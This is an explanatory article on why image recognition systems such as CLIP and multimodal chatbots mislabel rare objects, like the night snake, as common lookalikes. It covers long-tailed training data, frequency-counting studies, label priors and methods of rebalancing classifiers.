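# Why image recognition systems mislabel rare objects as common ones

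## What it means for a rare object to be mislabelled as a common one

Image recognition systems are programs that take a picture and name what it shows. When the object is rare, meaning that few of their training pictures contained it, they often return the name of a more common object that resembles it. They do this even when encyclopedias and field guides describe the rare object in detail.

The night snake, *Hypsiglena torquata*, is a standard example. This small nocturnal snake of western Mexico is one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to test recognition systems. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, a family of models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP reached 60 to 80% accuracy on ImageNet as a whole but stayed below 10% on more than ten classes, including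 the night snake. The chatbots GPT-4V and LLaVA also failed on it. Night snakes are not scarce in the wild (conservationists list the species as of least concern), but photographs labelled with their name are, and this is what "rare" means throughout this subject.

According to Parashar and colleagues, the chatbots often mislabel rare objects as "similar-looking yet more common concepts". The class lists in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) contain sixteen other snakes that a night snake could be mistaken for, including the garter snake, the king snake and two rattlesnakes, the diamondback and the sidewinder. People make a similar mistake when they take the desert nightsnake, a close relative, for a young rattlesnake, as they often do.

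The score of under 10% needs a large correction, though. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked expert ecologists to check ImageNet's test pictures of wild animals. The experts judged that 82% of the 50 pictures labelled "night snake" showed something else, which leaves nine real night snakes. Someone who identified every picture correctly would therefore score only 18% on this class. CLIP matched at most four of the 50 labels, so it could have recognised as many as four of the nine.

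Bad labels of this sort can even cause a correct answer to be counted as this error. ImageNet's class for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, consists almost entirely of photos of pet ferrets indoors. Luccioni and Rolnick suspect that an image search returned pets and that untrained annotators approved them. A chatbot that correctly labels one of these photos "domestic ferret" will be scored as having mistaken a rare animal for a common one.

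Newer models might do better on night snakes, but the most careful recent test does not settle the question. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 ImageNet classes and tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and other chatbots on them, but they left out most of the wildlife that takes an expert to identify because it is so hard to label.

### How a system arrives at a name

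The oldest of the three designs in common use is the classifier with a fixed list of labels. For each picture it computes one raw score, or logit, per label. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system then returns the label with the highest probability. If the only two likely labels are garter snake, with a logit of 2.0, and night snake, with a logit of 1.5, their probabilities are about 62% and 38%, and the system returns "garter snake". The user usually sees only the name, so they can't tell whether a wrong label beat the correct one narrowly or by a wide margin. This type of classifier also can't return a name that isn't on its list.

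CLIP is a vision-language model, which means it learns from pictures paired with text. It converts pictures and phrases, such as "a photo of a night snake", into lists of numbers that are close together when the picture and phrase match. To name a picture, it picks the candidate name whose phrase is closest to the picture. *Challenges of Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes the appeal of this method, which is that a user can add a new class by typing its name, with no labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition.

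The drawback is that the wording of the names affects the results. In *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), CLIP ranked the right ImageNet name first for 64.2% of pictures and among its top five for 89.4%. Some of the gap came from the names. The class "tusker" tended to score lower than "Asian elephant", apparently because it lacks the word "elephant".

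A multimodal chatbot writes its answer word by word and can write anything, so to grade it against a fixed set of classes, someone has to decide what counts as a match. That decision can change the score substantially. Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision, an open-source chatbot, the full list of 1,000 class names and counted any answer outside the list as wrong; it scored 43.4% on the original labels. When they replaced each answer outside the list with the listed name closest in meaning, the score rose to 52.7%. When they let the model answer freely and matched its answers to the list in the same way, it scored 62.0%.

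Multiple-choice tests also distort measured accuracy, because a night snake is easy to pick out when the alternatives are a teapot, a bus and a violin. In the same experiments, accuracy was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options were ones another model tends to confuse with the right one, instead of random ones.

### The long tail, and what "well documented" means

Training collections have many more pictures of some things than of others. In a collection of 10,000 captioned snake pictures covering ten species, for example, two species might have 4,000 pictures each, three more might share 1,700, and the remaining five might have 60 apiece, so that half the species account for only 3% of the pictures. Statisticians call this a long-tailed distribution. The species with many pictures are its head classes, and the five with the fewest are its tail classes.

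Real collections are far more uneven, even when their makers try to balance them. Parashar and colleagues examined the data behind MetaCLIP, a CLIP-like model whose builders gathered pictures for some 500,000 search phrases, with a cap of 20,000 per phrase. The average phrase brought in only about 1,200 pictures, and more than half brought in fewer than 50. One of those phrases was "tailed frog". It is also an ImageNet class, and Luccioni and Rolnick report that 96% of its test pictures are mislabelled, so scarcity seems to harm the test labels as well as the training data.

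Counting search phrases is a rough measure of how rare an object is, because one object can have several names. A better measure is concept frequency, the number of training images or captions that contain an object under any of its names, so "cash machine" and "ATM" count together.

Here, a rare object is "well documented" if there is a lot of text about it but few captioned pictures, as with the night snake. A chatbot's language model may have processed several descriptions of the bar behind the snake's eye. But CLIP learns what a named object looks like from pictures captioned with that name, and an encyclopedia article supplies at most a handful of those.

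### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

People often describe rare objects as out of distribution, meaning that the system's training data contained few or no examples of their kind. The term covers three distinct situations.

Sometimes the rare class was absent from the training data. *BioCLIP* (2023), which introduced a model for naming plants, animals and fungi, tested this case by removing a set of rare species from the training data and keeping 30 pictures of each for testing. A classifier that chooses from a fixed list of training labels cannot name these species correctly, because their labels are not on the list. A model that matches pictures to written names has a chance, because an unseen name may share words or meaning with names in the training data.

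It can do surprisingly well. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports on a CLIP model trained from scratch on a collection called YFCC-15M, whose captions turned out to contain no mention of two ImageNet dog breeds, the Kuvasz and the Dandie Dinmont terrier. The model still recognised 48% of the pictures of one and 20% of the other. (The count may have missed some mentions, so "never seen" is a little uncertain here.)

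In another situation, the training data included the class, but in only a few pictures. A new picture of that class is strictly speaking in distribution, but errors can arise when the proportions of the classes change between training and use. If 1 training picture in 100 shows a night snake and the other 99 show garter snakes, and a herpetologist in western Mexico then photographs the two equally often, the probability of each label, $P(y)$, has changed, while the look of each class, $P(x \mid y)$, has stayed the same. Statisticians call this label shift. A preference for garter snakes that improved the system's accuracy in training now reduces it.

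In the remaining case, the class is common but the setting or viewpoint is rare, as with a polar bear on grass or a chair seen from below. The training data may contain thousands of polar bears but almost none on grass.

The night snake problem is mainly one of rarely seen classes. The other two problems still overlap with it, because a class with 40 training pictures is unlikely to have been photographed from every side, and almost any new photograph of a tail class may show an unusual view.

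### A sibling's name or a vaguer one

A system that mislabels a night snake may call it another kind of snake, such as a garter snake, or give it only the general label "snake".

Sibling errors tend to repeat. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that in its fine-grained classification tests, 94.2% of a model's wrong answers confused the same true class with the same wrong class as an error in an earlier set of examples. The 100 most common confusions accounted for 45.5% of all mistakes. The model was therefore not guessing at random among similar classes. This pattern alone doesn't show that the wrong class is the more common one, which requires comparing how often the two classes occur in the training data.

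General-term errors occur mostly in chatbots, because ImageNet's list of labels has no plain "snake". *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) examined recent reasoning models on tasks such as naming the make, model and year of a car. Their answers were mostly correct but clearly tended towards the generic. The paper's hypothesis is that generic concepts are much more frequent in the training data than specific ones. If so, the error is similar to the sibling error, since a more common label, here "car", replaces a rarer one. The preference for general terms has limits, though. *Benchmarking Zero Shot Recognition with Vision Language Models* (2024) found that vision-language models do best with moderately fine-grained names.

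The two errors can differ in how much harm they do. A hiker who is told that a harmless snake is a "diamondback" may kill it, whereas the label "snake" only tells the hiker what was already obvious. Grading can also obscure the difference between the errors. If an examiner converts every free answer to the nearest name on a list of species, "snake" becomes a particular species, and a vague but true answer is recorded as a sibling error or, by luck, as a correct identification.

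### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

If a test has 990 pictures of a common snake and 10 of a rare one, a system that labels every picture as the common snake has an overall accuracy of 99%. Its per-class accuracy, the share of each class's pictures that it labels correctly, is 100% for the common snake and 0% for the rare one. The average of the two is 50%, the score expected from guessing between the two labels at random.

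A balanced test set, with equally many pictures of every class, keeps common classes from dominating the overall accuracy, but that figure may still barely change when a few classes fail. ImageNet's test set has 50 pictures of each of its 1,000 classes, so if accuracy on ten classes fell from 70% to zero, overall accuracy would drop by 0.7 percentage points. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) reports that a CLIP model with an overall accuracy of 67% scored zero on its ten worst classes.

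The classes with the lowest accuracy need not be the rarest, though. Tuskers are elephants, mostly African ones, so ImageNet's "tusker" class overlaps with its "African elephant" class. This overlap would cause errors however many tuskers the training data contained.

Per-class accuracy can hide errors within a class too. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 62% of ImageNet's "jay" pictures show the blue jay, one of 49 species of jay. A system that recognised only blue jays would score 62% on the class, and the score would not show that it failed on the other 48 species. Per-class accuracy also leaves out which wrong labels a system gave. Finding out whether a system tends to mislabel rare classes as common ones requires a confusion matrix, a table of how often pictures of each class receive each label, together with the number of training pictures in each class.

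Researchers have offered four explanations for the errors. The simplest is that the system was trained on too few pictures of the rare object to learn what it looks like. The second is that the system has learned a bias toward common labels, which determines its answer when the picture is ambiguous. The third is that rarity is largely incidental, and the errors come from close resemblance and unusual views, which would cause errors on common objects too. The fourth is that the system has information about the object, much of it from text, but fails to match the picture to the name.

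## The view that the system has seen too few pictures

According to this view, CLIP fails on night snakes because its training data included too few captioned photographs of them. Training adjusts the numbers CLIP uses to represent pictures and captions, so that each picture ends up close to its own caption and away from other captions. A name that occurs in 40 captions gets far fewer of these adjustments than one that occurs in 40,000.

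Many researchers believed something like this before anyone had checked it. Parashar and colleagues knew of no direct evidence tying CLIP's uneven accuracy to the mix of objects in its training data, probably because nobody had a tool for counting objects in collections of that size. In 2024 their group and another each published a way of counting, and both found that accuracy on an object rises with its count.

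### How to count an object in 400 million captions

In an ordinary classification dataset, every picture has a label, so it is easy to count the pictures of each object. Counting is harder with pictures from the web, which come only with whatever text somebody wrote next to them.

Parashar and colleagues used only the captions, so they didn't have to download any pictures. The text of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, takes up about 60 gigabytes, while the full collection takes up about ten terabytes. They asked ChatGPT for the common names for each object, which for the tiger include "Panthera tigris", and then searched for every caption containing any of those names. This kind of search also finds captions about other things, such as "tiger shark swimming in water" or the golfer Tiger Woods. So they gave each caption to a second language model, Llama-2,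 with a definition of the animal, asked whether "tiger" in that caption referred to it, and counted the captions where it did.

The definitions needed some care, since one candidate for the dog breed "samoyed" described a people of northwestern Siberia. The group checked 32 picture-caption pairs per object by hand and adjusted each definition until more than 85% of the accepted captions were right. They concede that they can't measure the accuracy of their counts over the whole collection, because nobody has labelled it. They also concede that their counts leave out any object that is visible in a picture but not mentioned in its caption.

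In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues looked at the pictures too. They counted 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. Most are names of objects, but some are scenes or activities, such as "brushing teeth".

They first built an index that lists, for each word, every caption containing it. To search for a name with several words, they kept only the captions that contained all of them. (A caption about a snake crossing a road at night would count as a mention of "night snake".) Then they ran RAM++, a program that tags pictures, over the whole collection. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and accepted a tag only if RAM++ assigned it a probability of at least 0.7. Finally, they counted a training example only if both the caption search and RAM++ found the concept in it.

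Requiring both excludes the snake on the road at night, as long as RAM++ doesn't label it a night snake. But RAM++ is itself an image recognition system, so it may make the same error the measurement is meant to explain. If it mislabels night snakes as garter snakes, it will undercount night snakes. Udandarao and colleagues repeated their analysis with counts from captions alone, which avoids this problem, and found the same trend.

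### Accuracy against the logarithm of the count

Parashar and colleagues split the classes of each test set into the 20% with the fewest captions and the remaining 80%. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scored 64.8% on the more common ImageNet classes and 55.2% on the rarest fifth. Its averages over nine test sets were 65.7% and 52.5%. With LAION-2B, which is about five times as large, the averages rose to 68.6% and 58.4%, so the gap narrowed from about 13 points to 10.

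Udandarao and colleagues give the relation a more exact form. They tested 34 models, which had learned from five collections of between 3 million and 400 million pictures, and plotted performance on each concept against its count. In all 16 of their main plots the points lay close to a straight line once the counts were on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) \approx a + b \,\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pictures of the concept, and $b$ is the number of percentage points a model gains each time $f$ grows tenfold. In the paper's words, the models need "exponentially more data to achieve linear improvements".

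Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 10 and that a system recognises 20% of the pictures of some snake. With ten times as many training pictures it would recognise 30%, with a hundred times as many 40%, and with 10,000 times as many 60%. If it started with 50 training pictures, it would need 500,000 to reach 60%. Doubling the pictures would add only 3 points.

The invented slope of 10 is fairly close to the real ones. Udandarao and colleagues report these average accuracies for one CLIP design, ViT-B/16, after training on four collections. CC-3M and CC-12M are two sets of captioned web pictures, and the number in each collection's name is its approximate size in millions.

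| Training collection | No pictures counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

From the "1–10" column to the last one, a tenfold increase in pictures comes with a gain of about 9 points for CC-3M, 10 for CC-12M, 7 for YFCC-15M and 6 for LAION-400M.

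Udandarao and colleagues computed a Pearson correlation for each line in their plots, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend. The correlations stayed significantly positive when the researchers lowered the tagger's threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 and to 0.5, which lets more wrong pictures into the counts. The trend also held across different prompt wordings and under two modified training methods meant to help CLIP generalise.

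Only ten of the 34 models are CLIP models, so the evidence on recognition is narrower than the total suggests. The other 24 generate pictures from text, and the main result for them is based on an automatic score of how attractive the pictures are. Existing human ratings of the generators gave inconsistent trends, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study in which six volunteers judged whether portraits by Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, looked like the public figures in the prompts. More famous people, meaning those with more captions, were drawn more recognizably. This fits the same pattern, but drawing a face from a name is a different task from naming a snake in a photograph.

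How often an object occurs in the training data also seems to matter when it appears alongside other objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of objects that had each occurred in the training data, but never together. The frequency of each object predicted how well CLIP matched these pictures to their captions.

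### Ruling out near-copies and the habits of the web

A model might do well on common objects because it has seen near-copies of the test photos. The more tiger photos a collection contains, the more likely it is that one of them closely resembles a tiger photo in the test. If this explains the model's success, the number of tiger photos wouldn't matter much apart from that.

To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with 200 million examples. They removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures and analysed a CLIP model trained on the other 150 million. Its accuracy fell substantially, which shows that near-copies help. But accuracy still rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so near-copies can't be the whole explanation.

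The control is weaker for some kinds of object than for others. According to the paper's appendix, the 50 million pictures removed were those most similar to ImageNet's validation images. But the analysis averages over 17 classification test sets, including separate ones for birds, flowers and aircraft. Near-copies of the bird, flower and aircraft test pictures could have stayed in the training data unless they also resembled something in ImageNet.

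Another possible problem is that all the collections come from the web, so the same concepts tend to be rare in each. The counts for the 4,029 concepts correlate strongly between collections, with a correlation of 0.63 between CC-3M and LAION-400M and 0.97 between CC-12M and YFCC-15M. This helps to explain why Parashar and colleagues could use counts from LAION to predict the accuracy of CLIP models with private training data. But it also means that repeating the analysis on four web collections gives much weaker evidence than four independent tests would. If something else about rare objects on the web makes them hard to recognize, it will affect the results for all four collections.

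Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model trained with SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts, and again found a straight line.

Artificial data aren't automatically balanced. *SynthCLIP* (2024), which examined CLIP training on generated pictures and captions, gives the example of a language model that receives the word "bird" and writes "a bird is resting on a tree", adding a tree nobody requested. Over many captions, such additions make trees too common. The paper's remedy was to discard captions selectively, so that those with rare concepts were more likely to be kept.

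The synthetic control changes how often each concept occurs, but it may not separate the quantity of pictures from their quality. Udandarao and colleagues themselves show that image generators draw rare things badly, such as a bird called the chuck-will's-widow and a small wind instrument called the ocarina. If the generator behind the artificial pictures was trained on web images, as most are, its pictures of rare objects were probably worse as well as fewer. A CLIP model could then fail on ocarinas because its training pictures of them didn't look like ocarinas.

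### How much the averages hide

To draw the straight lines, Udandarao and colleagues sorted concepts into bins by count, averaged the accuracy in each bin, dropped bins with very few concepts and fitted a line to the remaining averages. An average of 50% could mean that a model recognises every concept in the bin half the time, or that it recognises half of them nearly always and the rest hardly ever. A strong correlation between averages therefore doesn't mean that the count reliably predicts how well a model recognises a particular kind of snake.

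Some of the scatter is still visible in the plots for CC-3M and CC-12M, where accuracy varies more among the most frequent concepts, those with more than 10,000 pictures, than among concepts with moderate counts. Accuracy also dips for the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that many of their names are ambiguous ("watch", "fly", "bridge") or very broad ("dog" as opposed to "Boston terrier").

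Parashar and colleagues' results differ even more between test sets. With the LAION-400M model, accuracy was 29 points higher for common classes than for rare ones among birds (69.1% against 40.1%), but only 4 points higher among pet breeds. Among dishes of food, the rare classes did slightly better than the common ones, at 82.5% against 80.4%. Accuracy on aircraft types was very low, at 18.9% for the common ones and 8.4% for the rare ones. "Common" means common within one test set, so a common aircraft type may have fewer pictures on the web than a rare dish. Still, the relation between frequency and accuracy is much stronger for some kinds of object than for others. It did not hold for a set of textures, which Parashar and colleagues attribute to the labels, because "dotted" includes "polka dotted" and people use "smeared" and "stained" interchangeably.

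Comparing the rows of the table above reveals a bigger problem for the simple version of the view. The model trained on LAION-400M scored 52.1% on concepts with one to ten counted pictures, while the same design trained on CC-3M scored 39.2% on concepts with thousands. If the number of pictures of an object mattered most, the CC-3M model should have scored higher. The bins contain different concepts, so the comparison isn't exact, but anything rare among 400 million pictures is likely to be very rare among 3 million, which makes the LAION result more surprising. Presumably a model learns a good deal about a rare bird from pictures of other birds.

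The LAION model scored 51.8% on concepts with a count of zero, almost the same as on those with counts of one to ten. Two models of other sizes trained on the same collection did slightly better at zero than at one to ten. Either CLIP can recognise many things without any captioned pictures of them, or the counting method misses a lot of pictures. Udandarao and colleagues favour the second explanation. They call their counts noisy and chose the strict threshold knowing that it would miss some pictures, so they left the zeros out of their main plots. If they are right, counts are unreliable at the low end of the scale, where the night snake would be.

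Rare objects also tend to be hard to name for reasons other than their rarity. The rarest concepts in Udandarao and colleagues' counts include Cassin's finch, the prairie warbler, the vine snake and several airliners, all of which have close lookalikes, though some rare objects, such as the guillotine, have few. A test that compares rare concepts with common ones is therefore partly comparing objects with close lookalikes, such as finches and airliners, with more distinctive ones, such as dogs and chairs. Test labels for rare classes can also be wrong, as the ecologists' review of ImageNet's night snakes and tailed frogs showed, and wrong labels lower a system's measured accuracy however many pictures it has learned from. The choice of name also affects accuracy, which Parashar and colleagues raised merely by replacing class names with more common synonyms, without adding training pictures.

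Then there is the company that an object keeps. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers pasted a picture of a second object into ImageNet photographs and asked CLIP to name the original one. They compared its accuracy with the pointwise mutual information of the two concepts,

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)},$$

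which is high when two concepts occur together in the training data more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. The correlation with accuracy was 0.75, and the accuracy gap was about 10%. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each concept, this can't simply be the effect of common objects being easier. Further training on pasted pictures cut the gap to 1%, but the gains in accuracy did not extend to other datasets. A rare object that turns up in unusual surroundings may thus be hard to name for two reasons, and a plain count of its pictures captures only one of them.

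### Changing the mix before training

This evidence is all correlational. To find out whether scarcity causes the errors, researchers have to change how often objects appear in the training data, train a model on the altered data and compare its errors with the original model's.

MetaCLIP is the largest experiment of this sort, although its builders wanted a better model and were not testing a theory about rare objects. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct how OpenAI had assembled the training data for the original CLIP. They compiled 500,000 search phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database, and looked for them in 1.6 billion captions from the web. About 16,000 phrases, or 3.2%, accounted for 94.5% of all matches, while 114,000 phrases had no match.

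They then applied the cap of 20,000 matches per phrase. If a phrase has more matches than that, each match is sampled with a probability of 20,000 divided by the phrase's total number of matches. The word "photo" occurred 54 million times, so a caption containing it has about one chance in 2,700 of being selected for that word. A phrase with fewer than 20,000 matches keeps all of them.

This is why the cap left the tail in place. It removes pictures from the common phrases but can't add any to the rare ones, so a phrase that matched 30 captions before the cap matches at most 30 afterwards. By a rough calculation from the published totals, the 16,000 most common phrases had 5.35 billion of the 5.6 billion matches before the cap. At 20,000 each, they would have 320 million, against 250 million for the other 484,000 phrases together. Their share would drop from about 95% to about 56%, so 3%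 of the phrases would still have more than half of the matches.

Parashar and colleagues point to two more reasons why balancing the phrases doesn't balance the objects. Some phrases overlap, so an object with two names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", can fill two quotas. And a picture collected for one phrase often shows other things too, so a search for keyboards also brings in mice and computers.

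Even so, the cap improved the model. Using 400 million pairs and the same amount of training, Xu and colleagues got 60.8% on ImageNet without the cap and 65.5% with it. If the uncapped set was a random quarter of the pool, it would have contained only about a quarter of the available pictures of each rare object, while the capped set contained all of them. That would fit the too-few-pictures view well. But the cap also removed millions of pictures with uninformative captions (they give "untitled photo" as an example), which alone could have raised accuracy. Overall accuracy on ImageNet can't separate the two effects. In slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, a team that included Xu and Xie still argued that training CLIP on the web's raw mix would produce a bad model.

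Balancing a dataset by discarding pictures can lower accuracy when data are already scarce. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) cut CC-3M to half its size by removing pairs based on how frequent the words in their captions were. A CLIP model trained on this more balanced half scored 13.4% on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for a baseline half of the same size and 17.4% for the full, unbalanced collection. The better balance therefore recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost by discarding half of the pictures.

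Researchers can also collect the missing pictures, and *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) comes closest to doing this. A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them, such as that a night snake is a kind of snake. The researchers used one to gather EntityNet, a collection of 32.7 million pictures. They then compared a CLIP model trained on EntityNet with one of the same design trained on DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pictures. On a test with 1,010 classes from iNaturalist, a site where people post photographs of wildlife, the EntityNet model scored 38.3% and the DataComp model 16.7%. On a larger version with 10,000 classes, the scores were 26.1% and 12.6%. EntityNet had less than a fortieth of the pictures, and training on it took less than a twentieth of the computation.

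On ImageNet the order was reversed: EntityNet scored 61.5% and DataComp-1B 69.2%. Most of the difference came from the 590 classes that aren't living things, where EntityNet was 11 points behind, compared with less than 3 points on the 410 living ones. These results are good evidence that the choice of pictures can matter far more than their total number, and that a model can get much better at naming species without billions of examples. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the number of pictures per species, because the two collections also differ in many other ways.

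The same difficulty arises in explaining why models trained on smaller collections do worse. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) describes a model trained on 30 million pictures that does much worse than models trained on 5 to 10 billion. The paper hypothesizes that the larger collections cover a broader range of concepts, and also that its own machine-written captions used terms that were too general.

A cleaner experiment would start with an object that CLIP recognises well. Researchers could delete all but 50 of the garter snake pictures from a large collection, retrain the model on what remains, and see whether it now mislabels garter snakes as it does night snakes. The lookalikes, the test photographs and the name would be unchanged, so a drop in accuracy would have to come from the missing pictures. Kandpal and colleagues did the equivalent for text by removing documents about chosen facts before training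 a language model, which then answered questions about those facts less accurately. Udandarao and colleagues modelled their own plots on that work. It is a precedent for the method, but recalling a fact is not the same task as recognising a snake.

Even a perfect result from the garter snake experiment would explain only how often the system is wrong. Two models could each recognise 20% of night snakes, but one might call all the others garter snakes while the other spreads its mistakes over a dozen species, some of them rarer than the night snake. Both would have the same accuracy and sit at the same point on the plots of Udandarao and colleagues. A shortage of pictures gives a model a reason to be unsure about night snakes, but doesn't by itself explain why it would choose the garter snake in particular.

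## The view that a learned preference for common labels decides

An image recognition system can label a photograph "garter snake" even when the picture fits "night snake" much better, if garter snakes were common enough in the training data. On this view, the system often extracts enough information from the picture to tell the two species apart, but its label prior, the probability it assigns to each label before it processes the picture, outweighs that evidence. A prior in favour of garter snakes would explain why the system gives that particular wrong label.

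### The picture against the prior

Bayes' rule describes how the two should combine:

$$\frac{P(\text{night} \mid x)}{P(\text{garter} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{night})}{P(x \mid \text{garter})} \times \frac{P(\text{night})}{P(\text{garter})}$$

Here $x$ is the picture. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of one label against the other after the system has processed the picture. The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the picture fits one label than the other. The last fraction is the prior odds.

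Suppose a training collection has a million pictures of garter snakes and a thousand of night snakes. Half of the night snake pictures show a slim, blotched snake with its head under a leaf, but only 1% of the garter snake pictures do, so this appearance is 50 times as common among the night snake pictures. The collection still contains 10,000 such pictures of garter snakes and only 500 of night snakes, so the posterior odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the garter snake.

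A system that returns the most probable label will therefore label all 10,500 pictures "garter snake". This will be correct for 95% of them and wrong for every night snake. The system would return "night snake" only for a picture that fits that label more than 1,000 times better than "garter snake", perhaps one that clearly shows the bar behind the snake's eye.

The prior matters when more than one label plausibly fits the picture, but it can't override strong enough evidence against a label. Dogs are probably far more common in web pictures than garter snakes, but a picture of a night snake fits "dog" so badly that no realistic prior could make up the difference.

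### When the common answer is a mistake

If users photograph the two snakes in the same proportions as in the training data, "garter snake" is the best answer for the ambiguous pictures. A system that answered "night snake" instead would be wrong 20 times for every time it was right.

The best answer changes under label shift. For the herpetologist who photographs both species equally often, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 50 to 1 in favor of the night snake, and "night snake" would be right 98% of the time. The break-even point is one night snake for every 50 garter snakes. If night snakes are more common than that where the system is used, the answer that worked best in training is usually wrong.

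A balanced test set produces the same shift. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues show in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) that the best strategy for such a test is to pick the label under which the picture is most likely, ignoring how common the label is. A classifier that has learned its training data perfectly can therefore do badly on the rare classes in a balanced test. Some apparent failures to recognise rare objects come from training a system on one mix of classes and testing it on another.

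The best label also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the rare snake is dangerous and the common one harmless, then at odds of 0.05 the rare label is probably wrong, but it is still the better answer if missing the dangerous snake does more than 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Even a system with accurate probabilities would make a mistake here if it returned the most probable label without considering the harm done if that label is wrong.

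People make a similar error when they search for rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered displays, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. One explanation is a criterion shift, in which people see as well as before but require more evidence before they report a target. Later experiments by Wolfe's group support this, since false alarms became rarer as misses became more common. But people also stopped searching sooner when targets were rare, so they may never have looked at some of the tools they missed. Standard classifiers process the whole picture every time, so only the criterion shift has a counterpart in them.

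### How training builds the prior in

A classifier can learn how common each label is without being given the frequencies. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy, which for a picture with the correct label $y$ is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives that label. This penalty grows as the probability given to the correct label falls.

Take the 10,500 ambiguous pictures again, and suppose that the classifier can't tell them apart, so it gives "night snake" the same probability $p$ on all of them. Each picture of a night snake pushes the logit for "night snake" up by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, and each picture of a garter snake pushes it down by an amount proportional to $p$. If $p$ starts at 50%, the night snakes push up with a total force of 250 and the garter snakes push down with a force of 5,000. The logit falls until the two forces are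 equal:

$$500\,(1 - p) = 10{,}000\,p$$

This happens at $p = 1/21$, or about 4.8%, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives, so the prior is part of the correct solution to the training problem. Menon and colleagues accordingly treat a classifier's outputs as estimates of the probabilities in its training data.

Training lowers the logit for "night snake" a little on every picture with a different label. That includes nearly every picture in the collection, even all the dogs and teapots, and not just the ambiguous ones.

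On this view, adding pictures of common objects should make a system worse at recognizing rare ones, even if it has as many pictures of the rare ones as before. The too-few-pictures view, in its simple form, does not predict this. Fang, He and colleagues tested the prediction in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), using FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. They trained one network on six pictures of every class, and another on six of each rare class and 6,000 of each common one. The second network was less accurate on the rare classes. In some versions of the experiment its accuracy on them fell below 10%, worse than random guessing, because it gave many rare items the labels of common classes. A similar experiment on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had the same outcome.

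These are small networks and small pictures, but the experiment isolates the imbalance better than any comparison between web collections can.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a learned preference for common labels causes the errors, the network should still contain the information that distinguishes a rare object. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, looked for this information by dividing networks into two parts. The first and much larger part converts a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. The second part, the last layer, has a list of weights for each label. It computes a label's logit by multiplying each number in the representation by the corresponding weight and adding the results.

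Kang and colleagues noticed that labels with more training pictures had larger weights. They measured the size of each label's weights by the norm, which is the length of the weights treated as a vector. When a picture's features point roughly in the same direction as that vector, a larger norm gives the label a higher logit, so the system chooses that label in more of the borderline cases.

They then trained a network on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with training pictures removed so that classes range from 1,280 pictures to 5. Its test set has the same number of pictures for every class. After normal training, they froze the representation and briefly retrained only the last layer, drawing pictures from every class equally often. They also tried two fixes without retraining. One shrank the long weight vectors to make their lengths more equal. The other discarded the weights, averaged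 the representations of each class's training pictures and gave each new picture the label with the nearest average.

| Last layer | Over 100 pictures | 20–100 pictures | Under 20 pictures | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Retrained with balanced sampling | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Norms made more equal | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
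| Nearest class average | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 47.3% |

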